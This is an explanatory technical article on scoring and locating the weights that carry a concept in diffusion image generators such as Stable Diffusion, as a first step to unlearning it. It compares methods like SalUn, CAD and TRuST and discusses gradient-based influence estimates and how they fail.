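# Finding the Weights That Carry a Concept in a Generative Model Before Unlearning It

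## Concepts, weights and unlearning in image generators

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn a written prompt into a picture. They learn from enormous collections of captioned images, and some of what they learn to draw is unwanted, such as nudity or a painter's copyrighted style. Concept unlearning means editing a trained generator so that it stops drawing one such concept but still draws everything else. Some unlearning methods first score every weight in the model (every number that training adjusts) by how much it affects the concept, and then edit only the highest-scoring weights. The concept may be stored in those weights, and finding them may improve unlearning, but neither claim implies the other.

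### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that it makes pictures by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the basic recipe. Take a training image $x_0$, pick a step $t$ between 1 and $T$ at random, and mix in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

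The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so $x_1$ is almost the clean image and $x_T$ is almost pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ receives $x_t$ and $t$ and has to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared error:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$$

To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards from step $T$ to step 1. At each step it subtracts a scaled portion of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the same weights at each. A change to one weight therefore acts at every step, and its effect when the picture is nearly all noise may differ from its effect on the last details.

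*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the basis for Stable Diffusion, moved the diffusion process from pixels to a smaller array called a latent, $z$. An encoder compresses the image into the latent, and a decoder turns the result of the diffusion process back into pixels. In the paper's text-to-image model, a 256 × 256 colour image becomes a 32 × 32 × 4 latent, which has 48 times fewer numbers. A text encoder $\tau$ turns the prompt $y$ into one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), and the network receives these vectors as additional input. The loss is the same except that $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))$ replaces $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.

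The prompt gets a further push at generation time. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) describes a single network that trains both with a condition and with an empty one, written $\varnothing$. The sampler then runs the network twice at each step and combines the two predictions:

$$\hat\epsilon = (1-w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)$$

Here $c$ is the prompt and $w$ the guidance weight. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w=1$ the sampler uses the prompted prediction unchanged, and above 1 it goes past the prompted prediction, further from the unprompted one. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula in this form but with a range of 0 to 1 for $w$, which does not fit practice. The latent diffusion work used scales of 1.5 for a benchmark and 10 for its sample pictures.

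If the prompted and unprompted predictions for a concept are the same, guidance has no difference for $w$ to amplify, and the concept's word no longer changes the picture. But both predictions come from the same weights, so an edit meant for the prompted one can also shift the unprompted one, which is used in every image the model makes. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) gives these shared weights as a reason why suppressing a concept's weights may cause unintended forgetting, and adds a loss term to protect other concepts.

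### Where the prompt meets the weights

The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, a stack of mostly convolutional layers that shrinks the latent in stages and then enlarges it again. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), the network adds the step number inside its residual blocks and takes in the prompt through cross-attention.

Cross-attention works on two lists of vectors, one vector per location in the image features $\varphi(z_t)$ and one per token in $\tau(y)$. Three weight matrices turn these into queries, keys and values:

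$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K = W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V = W_V\,\tau(y)$$

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key vector. The layer compares the query of each location with the key of each token. The softmax turns these comparisons into shares that add up to 1, and the location receives a mixture of the value vectors in those proportions. In this way, as another textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), explains, each location can draw on the parts of the prompt that concern it. Given "a parachute over a church", a patch of sky might take most of its mixture from the value vector for "parachute".

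$W_K$ and $W_V$ multiply the prompt's vectors directly, so they are an obvious place to look for a concept. Other candidates in the same blocks are self-attention, in which image locations exchange information, and the feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each location separately. The feed-forward layer receives no text directly, but its input includes what earlier cross-attention layers added, so a concept's effect on the picture passes through it too.

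### What counts as unlearning

Machine unlearning started as the problem of removing part of a model's training data. Fan and colleagues describe the goal as a model that performs like one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Retraining is therefore the gold standard, but it takes too much compute to repeat for large image generators. In practice, people use approximate unlearning, which changes the trained weights until the model behaves acceptably.

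The retraining ideal does not suit concepts well. A concept such as "nudity" does not identify particular files to delete, as a request to delete someone's photographs does. Image generators also combine things they learned separately. Mansi and colleagues give the example of a child drinking beer, which a model could compose from harmless pictures of children and of beer, so deleting every picture of the combination and retraining would not reliably prevent it. The working definition instead describes how an unlearned model should behave. It should no longer draw the target concept when prompted for it, and should still draw the retained concepts, meaning everything else, about as well as before. Mansi and colleagues add a third aim, that the procedure should need little computation and little unsafe data.

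These aims conflict even in tiny models. In *Gradient Surgery for One-shot Unlearning on Generative Model*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a variational autoencoder, an older kind of generator, on handwritten 1s, 3s and 8s, then tried to remove the 1s. Their method took 13 seconds, compared with 219 for the original training, and cut the share of 1s among generated digits from 34.3% to 15.3%, with some loss of image quality. Plain gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse on the unwanted data, took one second but only cut the share to 26.4% and damaged quality more. Bae and colleagues also show a grid of samples with no 1s, but such grids are weak evidence of removal, since their classifier still labelled roughly one output in seven as a 1.

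Fan and colleagues found the same tension in a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They tried to make the model forget the "airplane" class. Gradient ascent and training on random labels damaged its images of the other classes, while after further training on the remaining data it still generated airplanes. A model retrained without airplanes generated unrelated images for that label and preserved the other classes. The evidence is again a handful of sample images, but the failures are severe enough to be visible in them.

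### "Concept neurons" and two kinds of influence

Researchers who look for a concept's weights often call them concept neurons, which is misleading. The term comes from neuroscience, where it refers to cells in the human brain that respond to particular people or things. A unit in a neural network resembles such a cell in that its activation rises and falls with the input, so one can watch it respond to parachutes and not to churches. Mansi and colleagues instead use the term for a single weight in a query, key or value matrix, where changing that weight measurably changes how the model draws the concept. A weight has no activation and stays the same for every prompt, so researchers can connect it to a concept only by altering it or calculating what altering it would do.

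The term "concept neuron" is also used for weights with opposite effects. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Cones*, used it early on for individual parameters in the key and value matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They identified weights that, when reduced, helped the model reproduce a new subject, such as a particular cat known from a few photographs. Setting those weights to zero made the cat appear, whereas unlearning methods set "concept neurons" to zero to make something disappear.

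"Influence" has a double meaning as well. In the older and better-known sense it belongs to a training example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, consider what happens to a model's fitted weights $\hat\theta$ if one training example $z$ counts slightly more in the training loss. To first order the weights move in proportion to

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -H_{\hat\theta}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

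where $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on that example and $H_{\hat\theta}$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Dividing by $-n$, for $n$ training examples, approximates the effect of deleting the example, with no retraining. The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and the Hessian is enormous: for a generator with 1.45 billion weights, the size of the latent diffusion text-to-image model, it would have about $2\times10^{18}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out and estimate its products with vectors. For deep generators Bae and colleagues consider even the approximation impractical, and their method works with plain gradients instead.

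Locating a concept means estimating how much each weight influences its generation. *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Nguyen, Phan and Doan, 2024) uses $J(c,w)$ for any measure of how well a model with weights $w$ generates concept $c$, and estimates how $J$ would change if one weight $w_i$ in the trained model were set to zero. This definition doesn't involve the training data, and the estimate needs a gradient but no Hessian. Influence functions, by contrast, trace a behaviour back to the training examples that produced it. Neither method measures whether a weight stores a concept. For example, a weight that sharpens the edges of every object may also score highly for parachutes.

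### The localisation hypothesis

Nguyen and colleagues explicitly present the step from influence to storage as a hypothesis. They propose that knowledge of a concept sits in a small number of components, which in their work are individual weights, and that removing these stops the model from generating the concept without affecting others. Earlier work by Basu and colleagues found that knowledge in diffusion models is spread over a set of U-Net components. Both views can be true, since a few weights may be scattered across many layers.

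Editing a small set of weights changes less of the model, so it should do less damage to the retained concepts, and it may need less training. The edit is also easier to explain, because one can list what changed and give a reason for each choice, which is hard to do after retraining a whole network.

The hypothesis does not specify how small "small" is, and taken literally it requires all other concepts to stay strictly unaffected, which hardly any edit to a shared network will achieve. Experiments can therefore only support it by degrees. A successful edit might also have a simpler explanation. Restricting an edit to a few weights limits how far the model can move, which could protect the retained concepts whichever weights are chosen. To test for this, an experimenter needs a random-mask control, which applies the same edit to the same number of randomly chosen weights. Even if the selected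 weights do influence the concept, that influence might be a poor guide to which weights to edit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a finding by Hase and colleagues that, in language models, editing layers that causal analysis had not picked out can also change stored facts.

### From scores to checks

To unlearn a concept such as "parachute", researchers first choose a concept objective, a number that changes as parachutes become more or less present in the output. Each weight then gets an influence score, and a rule turns the scores into a mask that marks each weight as editable or fixed. Researchers can test the mask before the edit, for instance against a random one. A paper that skips this test can still report a method that works, but it has little evidence that the scores are the reason. The edit may set the selected weights to zero, or it may retrain them while the others stay fixed, as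 in SalUn and TRuST (Mansi and colleagues). Finally, researchers check the model for damage and for the concept's return.

Four kinds of measurement recur in those checks.

- **Fréchet Inception distance (FID)** compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An image-recognition network converts both sets into feature vectors, and FID is the distance between the two distributions of features. Lower is better. Some papers report ΔFID, the change from the unedited model. Because FID compares whole collections, it can miss the loss of one rare concept.
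- **CLIP score** measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a model that maps pictures and texts into a common space, and the score is their similarity there, usually multiplied by 100. Higher is better on retained prompts. In the tests by Mansi and colleagues, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 31.3.
- **Detector counts** record how often an automatic classifier finds the target in generated images. The unedited model's count matters here. When Nguyen and colleagues ran an image classifier on the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, it recognised 98.6% of the French horns but only 7.2% of the cassette players, so a low count for cassette players after an edit proves very little.
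- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of prompts designed to bring back a removed concept that succeed. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of such prompts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{A}} D(I_c)$$

where $I_c$ is the image that the edited model makes from prompt $c$, and $D$ is 1 if a detector finds the concept in it and 0 otherwise.

An attack success rate depends on the detector as well as the model. To detect nudity, Mansi and colleagues use NudeNet but ignore its labels for covered body parts, faces, bare feet and bare bellies. Counting these labels would raise every rate. The choice of prompts matters even more. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 before any unlearning, they measured a rate of 17.9% with I2P, a standard collection of inappropriate prompts, and 98.9% with P4D, an attack that optimises its prompts using access to the model's weights. A rate of 10% after unlearning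 would therefore be a much larger improvement on P4D than on I2P.

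## Choosing what to measure and where to look

An influence score is a derivative, so the weights it ranks highest depend on which quantity researchers differentiate. SalUn, Cones, TRuST and CAD (Component Attribution for Diffusion Model, by Nguyen and colleagues) each differentiate a different quantity. They also search different parts of the network, so a "concept neuron" found by one method may never have been a candidate in another.

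### Error on pictures of the concept

SalUn uses the ordinary training loss. Fan and colleagues take a set $D_f$ of images of the concept, paired with its prompt $c$, and measure how badly the model denoises them:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(z_0,c)\in D_f,\,t,\,\epsilon}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

They borrowed this choice from gradient ascent, and they note that the forgetting losses of other unlearning methods could also work. Their choice takes little compute because each noised image needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, without generating any images.

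A large gradient means that changing the weight would change how well the model denoises pictures of, say, parachutes. But those pictures also contain sky and grass, and the loss counts an error in the sky the same as an error in the parachute. The formula also doesn't compare parachutes with anything else, so a weight that matters for denoising every kind of picture can score highly. Low noise levels are another problem, because when $t$ is small the parachute is still visible in $z_t$, and the network can predict much of the noise from the image, whatever it has learned about the word.

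Liu and colleagues start from a similar loss in Cones but want the opposite result. To implant a particular cat, they usually pair three to five photographs with a prompt like "A V* cat", in which V* is a made-up name for it. In their notation the network predicts the clean image, $\hat x_\theta$, instead of the noise, which is equivalent because either prediction determines the other. The objective has two terms:

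$$L_{\text{con}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\omega_t\|\hat x_\theta(x_t,t,c^{V*})-x\|^2\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\omega_t\|\hat x_\theta(x'_t,t,c')-x'\|^2\big]$$

The first term falls when the model reconstructs the cat in the photographs $x$. The second term applies to pictures $x'$ of other cats with their own prompts $c'$ and stops the model from turning every cat into this one. The factor $\omega_t$ weights the noise levels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

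This is the only one of the four objectives that includes anything the model should keep. A weight that helps with one cat but ruins the others scores lower, whereas SalUn's score would not reflect the harm to the others. However, the weights that Cones finds are better described as weights that interfere with drawing the cat. They can hardly be where the model stored the connection between the name V* and this cat, because it had never learned that connection.

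### The difference a prompt makes

CAD measures how much the concept's prompt changes the predicted noise. Nguyen and colleagues generate images with the prompt $c$, add noise to them, and run the network once with $c$ and once with a neutral prompt $c_b$, for example the empty string:

$$J(c,\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z_t,t,\epsilon}\,\|\text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_b)]-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\|^2$$

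The operator sg, for "stop gradient", treats the neutral prediction as a constant during differentiation.

This is a natural choice because, with an empty neutral prompt, $J$ is the average squared size of the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. Sky that the network would predict the same way under either prompt adds nothing to $J$, and noise levels at which the picture is already clear enough for the prompt to make little difference add little.

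$J$ measures only the size of the prompt's effect, regardless of what the effect looks like. If "parachute" also makes the model draw more sky, the weights that produce the extra sky get a score too. A weight that strengthens the influence of all prompts would also rank highly.

The stop-gradient operator has a less obvious consequence. Write $a$ for the neutral prediction and $b$ for the prompted one. With and without the operator, the derivatives for a weight $\theta_i$ are

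$$2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(b-a)\cdot\frac{\partial b}{\partial\theta_i}\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[(b-a)\cdot\Big(\frac{\partial b}{\partial\theta_i}-\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta_i}\Big)\Big]$$

If a weight shifts the prompted and unprompted predictions equally, changing it leaves the gap between them unchanged. The gap's derivative with respect to that weight is therefore zero, but it usually isn't zero when a stop-gradient operator treats the unprompted prediction as fixed. The operator makes sense during training, where it keeps the model from closing the gap by moving its unprompted prediction towards the concept. When the operator is used in a score, however, the score can attribute to a concept weights that the model uses for every picture.

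Nguyen and colleagues rejected the training loss, citing earlier work on concept erasure in which optimising that loss removed concepts less well. This is indirect evidence, since a loss that performs poorly over hundreds of training steps might still work well for ranking weights once. They do use the training loss for the reverse task, making a concept appear more often. There, $J$ is minus the denoising error on five real photographs of an object. This is close to the Cones objective without its second term, and like Cones, the method zeroes weights to make the concept appear more often. The "positive" and "negative" weights in their paper therefore come from two different objectives and are not opposite ends of one ranking.

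### Scoring the finished picture

Mansi and colleagues object to noise-based scores because predicted noise has no direct connection to the concept. The sampler combines dozens of predictions into one picture, and a weight with a large effect on one of them may leave no visible trace in the result. TRuST therefore builds its score on the CLIP score between the prompt and the finished image $I_\theta(c)$. With $E_{\text{img}}$ and $E_{\text{txt}}$ for CLIP's two encoders, that is

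$$J_{\text{CLIP}}(\theta)=\cos\big(E_{\text{img}}(I_\theta(c)),\,E_{\text{txt}}(c)\big)$$

This objective needs no photographs of the concept, and it works as easily for a combination such as "boy holding a gun" as for a single word.

But the gradient has to travel back through the whole process that made the image. If the sampler takes $S$ steps and $z_{k-1}$ is the latent that step $k$ produces, the chain rule gives

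$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\sum_{k=1}^{S}\frac{dJ}{dz_{k-1}}\,\frac{\partial z_{k-1}}{\partial\theta}$$

where the last factor is the direct effect of the weights at step $k$, with the incoming latent held constant. TRuST uses 40 steps and classifier-free guidance, which means 80 network evaluations for one image. An exact gradient must either keep the intermediate results of all 80 in memory or compute them again on the way back. There are cheaper approximations. One keeps only the terms for the last few steps. Another skips the sampler and estimates the clean latent from a single noisy one:

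$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Mansi and colleagues do not explain how they compute the gradient. They report a peak memory of 13.6 GB for one version of TRuST with a batch of five, which seems far too little to store every intermediate result and suggests they used a shortcut. The choice of method affects the ranking, because a gradient through only the last steps would favour weights that refine details over weights that determine, early on, whether the picture contains a dog.

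CLIP's mistakes also affect the score. If it rates a picture of a gun without a boy as a fair match for "boy holding a gun", weights for guns in general will rank highly. Mansi and colleagues regard CLIP as a natural fit because the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a CLIP model. That could equally be a weakness, since a distinction that the encoder represents badly may be lost in both the generator and the score. The evaluation is also somewhat circular, because they judge the removal of concept combinations partly by CLIP score. Their nudity results avoid this problem because they use NudeNet for the counting.

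### The comparison with SalUn++

To compare the two kinds of score, Mansi and colleagues built SalUn++, a version of SalUn that recomputes its noise-based mask at every training step. They timed it against SalUn and two versions of TRuST on one A100 GPU. The TRuST versions differ in their training loss, with CIP penalising the number of selected weights and CSR penalising the sensitivity of the predicted noise to the weights. The last column below shows the time per step.

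| Method | Score | Mask | Steps | Images | Hours | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | noise | fixed | 1,300 | 800 | 2 | 5.5 |
| SalUn++ | noise | recomputed | 900 | 800 | 6 | 24 |
| TRuST (CSR) | CLIP | recomputed | 60 | 350 | 0.25 | 15 |
| TRuST (CIP) | CLIP | recomputed | 100 | 350 | 0.72 | 26 |

SalUn and SalUn++ offer the cleanest comparison here because they differ only in how they treat the mask. SalUn++ recomputes it, which cut the number of steps by about a third but tripled the running time. According to Mansi and colleagues, recomputing the mask also reduced the damage to nearby concepts, though by much less than TRuST did.

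TRuST needed 9 to 15 times fewer steps than SalUn++, and Mansi and colleagues conclude that the CLIP-based score and the recomputed mask are both necessary. The experiment doesn't show that the score is necessary, because the methods also differ in their loss, the number of images and probably the size of the mask. SalUn trains the model to respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a different prompt, whereas TRuST minimises CIP or CSR, and either loss might need fewer steps with any mask. SalUn lets half of the weights change by default, while the masks in TRuST's threshold tests contain 7 to 34 weights.

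A SalUn++ step takes about as long as a TRuST step, even though SalUn++ never has to generate an image for its score, probably because it computes each mask from more data. In the paper's cost analysis, SalUn computes its score over the whole forgetting set and TRuST over as few as five examples, so SalUn++ might be much faster if it also used five. TRuST's running times are also uncertain. The appendix gives 16 seconds per step for CSR and 23 for CIP, which roughly fits the table, but it also gives 2–3 hours for a CSR experiment and 3–4 hours for a CIP one, several times the totals above.

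A fair test of the CLIP score would change only the objective and keep the training loss, images, mask size and searched layers the same.

### What layer-level tracing found

Other researchers look for the layers that matter instead of scoring single weights. Their main tool is causal tracing, also called activation patching, which comes from work on language models. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) describes running the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, then swapping internal activations between the two runs. If copying one layer's activations from the clean run into the corrupted run restores the parachute, that layer is sufficient to change the output. Researchers call such a layer a causal state.

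Basu, Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Stable Diffusion in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). In the U-Net, they found causal states for visual attributes in many places, including outside the cross-attention layers, whereas factual knowledge in language models had been found mostly in a few neighbouring layers near the middle. In the text encoder, they found only one causal state, in the first self-attention layer. They used it for a fast edit that calculates new weights from a formula instead of training them.

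In a follow-up, *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024), Basu, Rezaei and colleagues tested how far these findings apply to other generators. Causal states were again spread across the U-Nets to varying degrees, except in DeepFloyd's, which had no strong ones. The single causal state in the text encoder appeared in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, but not in SD-XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses the language model T5. They concluded that it arises only when a model uses a single CLIP text encoder. The text encoder is therefore not a reliable place to look across generators. Editing it also leaves the U-Net's ability to draw the concept intact.

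These results concern the activations of whole layers. A layer in Stable Diffusion can contain millions of weights, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that weights within the same causal layer may play different roles. Tracing can therefore help identify which layers to search, but it doesn't estimate how many of their weights matter.

### Which weights to search

Most weight-level searches cover only part of the model. Cones searches the key and value matrices because earlier work on customised generation had found that these dominate how the model draws a subject. TRuST adds the query matrices, and Mansi and colleagues justify the restriction by citing studies that locate concept information mainly in cross-attention. The overview in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* broadly supports them, describing cross-attention as bringing in the content of the prompt and self-attention as dealing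 more with spatial layout. But the 2023 tracing results also showed information elsewhere, and a search confined to cross-attention cannot show how much it leaves out.

CAD searches every linear layer of the U-Net, including those in self-attention and the feed-forward layers. A feed-forward layer contains two weight matrices, and the second writes the result back into the image features. Cutting weights in this second matrix can block a concept's contribution even when the prompt has passed through cross-attention undisturbed. But the self-attention and feed-forward matrices act on image features whatever the prompt was, so a careless choice of weights there is more likely to affect other concepts.

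Gradients can also be used to select a whole layer. *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, by Cai, Tan and Asif, computes gradients once, picks a single layer using measures of layer importance and gradient alignment, and updates only that layer. The paper reports results comparable to existing methods on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark for removing styles and objects, with much less computation. If editing one layer is enough to suppress a concept, an edit may work in a much smaller part of the model than the part that tracing marks as causal.

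Newer generators replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a long stack of similar blocks, and researchers have so far mostly searched these models for the blocks that carry a concept. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) ranks the blocks of three such models by how much they contribute to different kinds of knowledge, such as artists' styles, celebrities, places and animals. In SANA, the same few blocks consistently ranked highest. In PixArt-α, the contributions were more spread out, although some blocks still dominated. In FLUX, intervening on the selected blocks disrupted images of copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more than images of animals, as judged by the vision-language model LLaVA. The paper suggests that knowledge about animals is more spread out, but the ranking may also have worked less well for animals.

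"Concentrated" means something much weaker here than in work on single weights. The comparison across the three models counts how often each block ranks in the top 40% for a kind of knowledge, whereas CAD erases an object by removing 0.1% of the weights. A concept could depend on only a few blocks and still involve a large share of the weights inside them.

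## Computing an influence score for every weight

Once researchers have chosen a concept objective $J$, a backward pass through the network gives them its derivative with respect to every weight. That derivative describes what happens when a weight changes very slightly, but unlearning methods often do something more drastic, such as setting the weight to zero. Suppose one weight moves from $w$ to $w+\delta$ and all the others stay fixed. Write $g$ for the first derivative of $J$ with respect to this weight and $h$ for the second. A Taylor expansion then gives

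$$J(w+\delta)-J(w)\approx g\,\delta+\tfrac12 h\,\delta^2$$

If every weight is nudged by the same small $\delta$, $g$ alone determines the ranking. Removing a weight means setting $\delta=-w$, so the effect also depends on the weight's original size.

### Gradient size

SalUn's weight saliency is the absolute gradient of the denoising loss on pictures of the concept:

$$s_i=\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right|$$

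If every weight may move by the same small distance, the weights with the largest $s_i$ can change the loss the most. One step of gradient descent gives the same ranking, because it moves each weight by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and so changes the loss by about $-\eta g^2$. Gradient size is therefore a reasonable way to choose which weights to retrain, as Fan and colleagues do.

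The prediction only covers the first steps of fine-tuning. Mansi and colleagues found that the gradient magnitudes for a concept changed significantly at every step, so a ranking from the original model soon goes out of date. SalUn also ranks weights by their effect on the denoising loss but trains with a different loss, so a highly ranked weight may have little effect on the loss used in training.

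It also matters when the absolute value is taken. Fan and colleagues average the loss over all pictures first, so contributions with opposite signs cancel. If one picture gives a weight a gradient of +3 and another gives it −3, the score is 0. When Mansi and colleagues restate the formula, they take the absolute value for each example and then add the results, which would give the same weight a high score. (Their version also differentiates the noise error itself instead of its square. This is probably shorthand, because the true noise doesn't depend on the weights and would drop out.)

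A more basic weakness of gradient size is that it depends on the scale of a layer's inputs. If a layer computes $wx$, doubling $w$ and halving $x$ everywhere leaves the network's pictures unchanged but halves $\partial J/\partial w$. Ranking weights from different layers by gradient size therefore partly ranks the layers by the size of their inputs.

### Weight times gradient

Setting $\delta=-w$ and dropping the second-order term gives an estimate of how far $J$ falls when the weight becomes zero:

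$$J(w)-J(0)\approx w\,g$$

CAD uses this product as its score. A positive score predicts that zeroing the weight weakens the concept, and a negative score predicts that zeroing strengthens it. Doubling $w$ and halving $x$ leaves the score unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues derived the Taylor estimate as a shortcut. Shah and colleagues had earlier measured the importance of a model's components by switching off random subsets, recording the output each time and fitting a linear regression. Explaining a single prediction took 100,000 trials for an image classifier and 200,000 for a language model. Image generators have far too many weights for this method, and each trial can require a whole sampling run. The Taylor estimate needs only a forward and a backward pass.

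Three invented weights show how far the two scores can disagree:

| Weight | $w$ | $g$ | Gradient size | $w\cdot g$ | Predicted effect of zeroing on $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 8 | 8 | 0.08 | falls by 0.08 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | falls by 0.20 |
| C | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.24 | rises by 0.24 |

Weight A's gradient is 20 times as large as weight B's, so ranking by gradient size puts A first. But A is already so close to zero that zeroing it has little effect. Zeroing B weakens the concept most, and zeroing weight C strengthens it.

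Retraining, unlike zeroing, can push a weight past zero. Moving A by only 0.025, from 0.01 to −0.015, would lower $J$ by 0.20. A is therefore a good weight to retrain but a poor one to zero, so a mask that works for one kind of edit may work badly for the other.

### When the estimate fails

Now give B a second derivative of 1.6. Including the second-order term, the effect of zeroing it is

$$J(0)-J(w)\approx -wg+\tfrac12hw^2=-0.20+\tfrac12\times1.6\times0.25=0$$

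The curvature cancels the whole predicted effect of setting B to zero. Halving B would lower $J$ by 0.05, the most that changing this weight can achieve, but reducing B further to zero would bring $J$ back to its original value.

The second-order term grows with the square of the weight, while the first-order term grows only linearly. With the same second derivative, the correction for A would be 0.00008, negligible next to 0.08. The estimate is thus least reliable for large weights, which are also the ones that multiplying by $w$ moves up the ranking.

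The score can also underestimate a weight's influence where the loss is flat. If $g$ is close to zero, so is the score, even when removing the weight would have a large effect. This is a particular risk with the ordinary training loss, because training has already driven its average gradient towards zero. The gradient on a few pictures of one concept usually isn't zero, but it may be small compared with the curvature.

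Zeroing many weights at once adds another error. For a set $S$ of weights, with $H_{ij}$ for the second derivative of $J$ with respect to weights $i$ and $j$, the estimate becomes

$$\Delta J\approx-\sum_{i\in S}w_ig_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}H_{ij}\,w_iw_j$$

CAD keeps only the first sum, which ignores interactions between weights. Attention multiplies queries by keys, so a weight in the query matrix and one in the key matrix may have an effect only through their product. For example, if $J=w_1w_2$ and both weights equal 1, each has a score of 1, so the predicted fall from zeroing both is 2. The actual fall is only 1, because zeroing either weight already reduces $J$ to 0.

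When two weights back each other up, the error is reversed, and their scores understate their combined effect. Take $J=1-(1-w_1)(1-w_2)$, again with both weights equal to 1. Either weight can sustain the concept without the other, so both have a gradient of zero and a score of zero, yet removing both takes $J$ from 1 to 0. A method that selects weights by score would never choose either. Measuring every interaction isn't feasible, because 100,000 weights form about five billion pairs.

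Nguyen and colleagues report that their linear estimate correlates well with the true change when they remove small random sets of weights. The effect looks much less linear in another experiment in the same paper, where they enlarged weights with negative scores. This should suppress a concept just as removing weights with positive scores does. To first order, multiplying a weight by $c$ changes $J$ by $(c-1)wg$, so a factor of 1.5 should have half the effect of a factor of 2.

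| Negative weights multiplied by | Accuracy on target class | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| 1.5 | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 70.6% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 35.8% |

These figures are averages over ten objects, and an image classifier judged whether the generated pictures showed the object in the prompt. At 1.5, no object's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point, but at 2 nearly all of the target pictures became unrecognisable. A classifier can miss gradual change, since a slightly distorted French horn still counts as a French horn. Even so, the abrupt drop suggests that scores from the unedited model predict poorly how strongly a large edit will act.

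### Squared gradients

A third score squares the gradient for each example and then averages. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* by Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) uses it to make image classifiers forget a class or a set of pictures. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes it as

$$F_i(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\left(\frac{\partial L(x,y)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2$$

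where $D$ is a dataset of inputs $x$ with labels $y$. This is the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information matrix. The weight with gradients of +3 and −3 gets a score of 9 here. In general, $F_i$ equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance of the gradient across examples, so it also captures weights that help with some pictures and hurt with others.

Like gradient size, Fisher information describes the effect of a small change to a weight. If a weight changes by $\delta$, the loss on a typical example changes by about $|\delta|\sqrt{F_i}$. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and training has reached its minimum, the average gradient is zero and $F_i$ approximates the second derivative, so the average loss rises by about $\tfrac12F_i\delta^2$. A change in either direction then makes the loss worse, so squaring the gradient loses no useful information about direction.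 But a model at the minimum for its whole training set may not be at the minimum for the part it is supposed to forget.

To predict the effect of removing a weight instead, one would again set $\delta=-w$, which gives $\tfrac12F_iw_i^2$. Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1989, also uses second derivatives to decide which weights a network can do without, and ignores interactions between weights.

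Foster and colleagues begin with a deliberately naive method, which zeroes every weight with a positive Fisher score on the data to be forgotten, $D_f$. Since that is probably most of the network, it would destroy everything else too. They therefore compare the score with the one for the full training set and select a weight only if

$$F_i(D_f)>\alpha\,F_i(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how specialised a weight must be. They multiply each selected weight by $\lambda F_i(D)/F_i(D_f)$, or by 1 if that is smaller. With $\lambda=1$, a weight that is 50 times as important for the forgotten data keeps 2% of its value, whereas a borderline one keeps much more. $F_i(D)$ needs computing only once, after which the training data can go.

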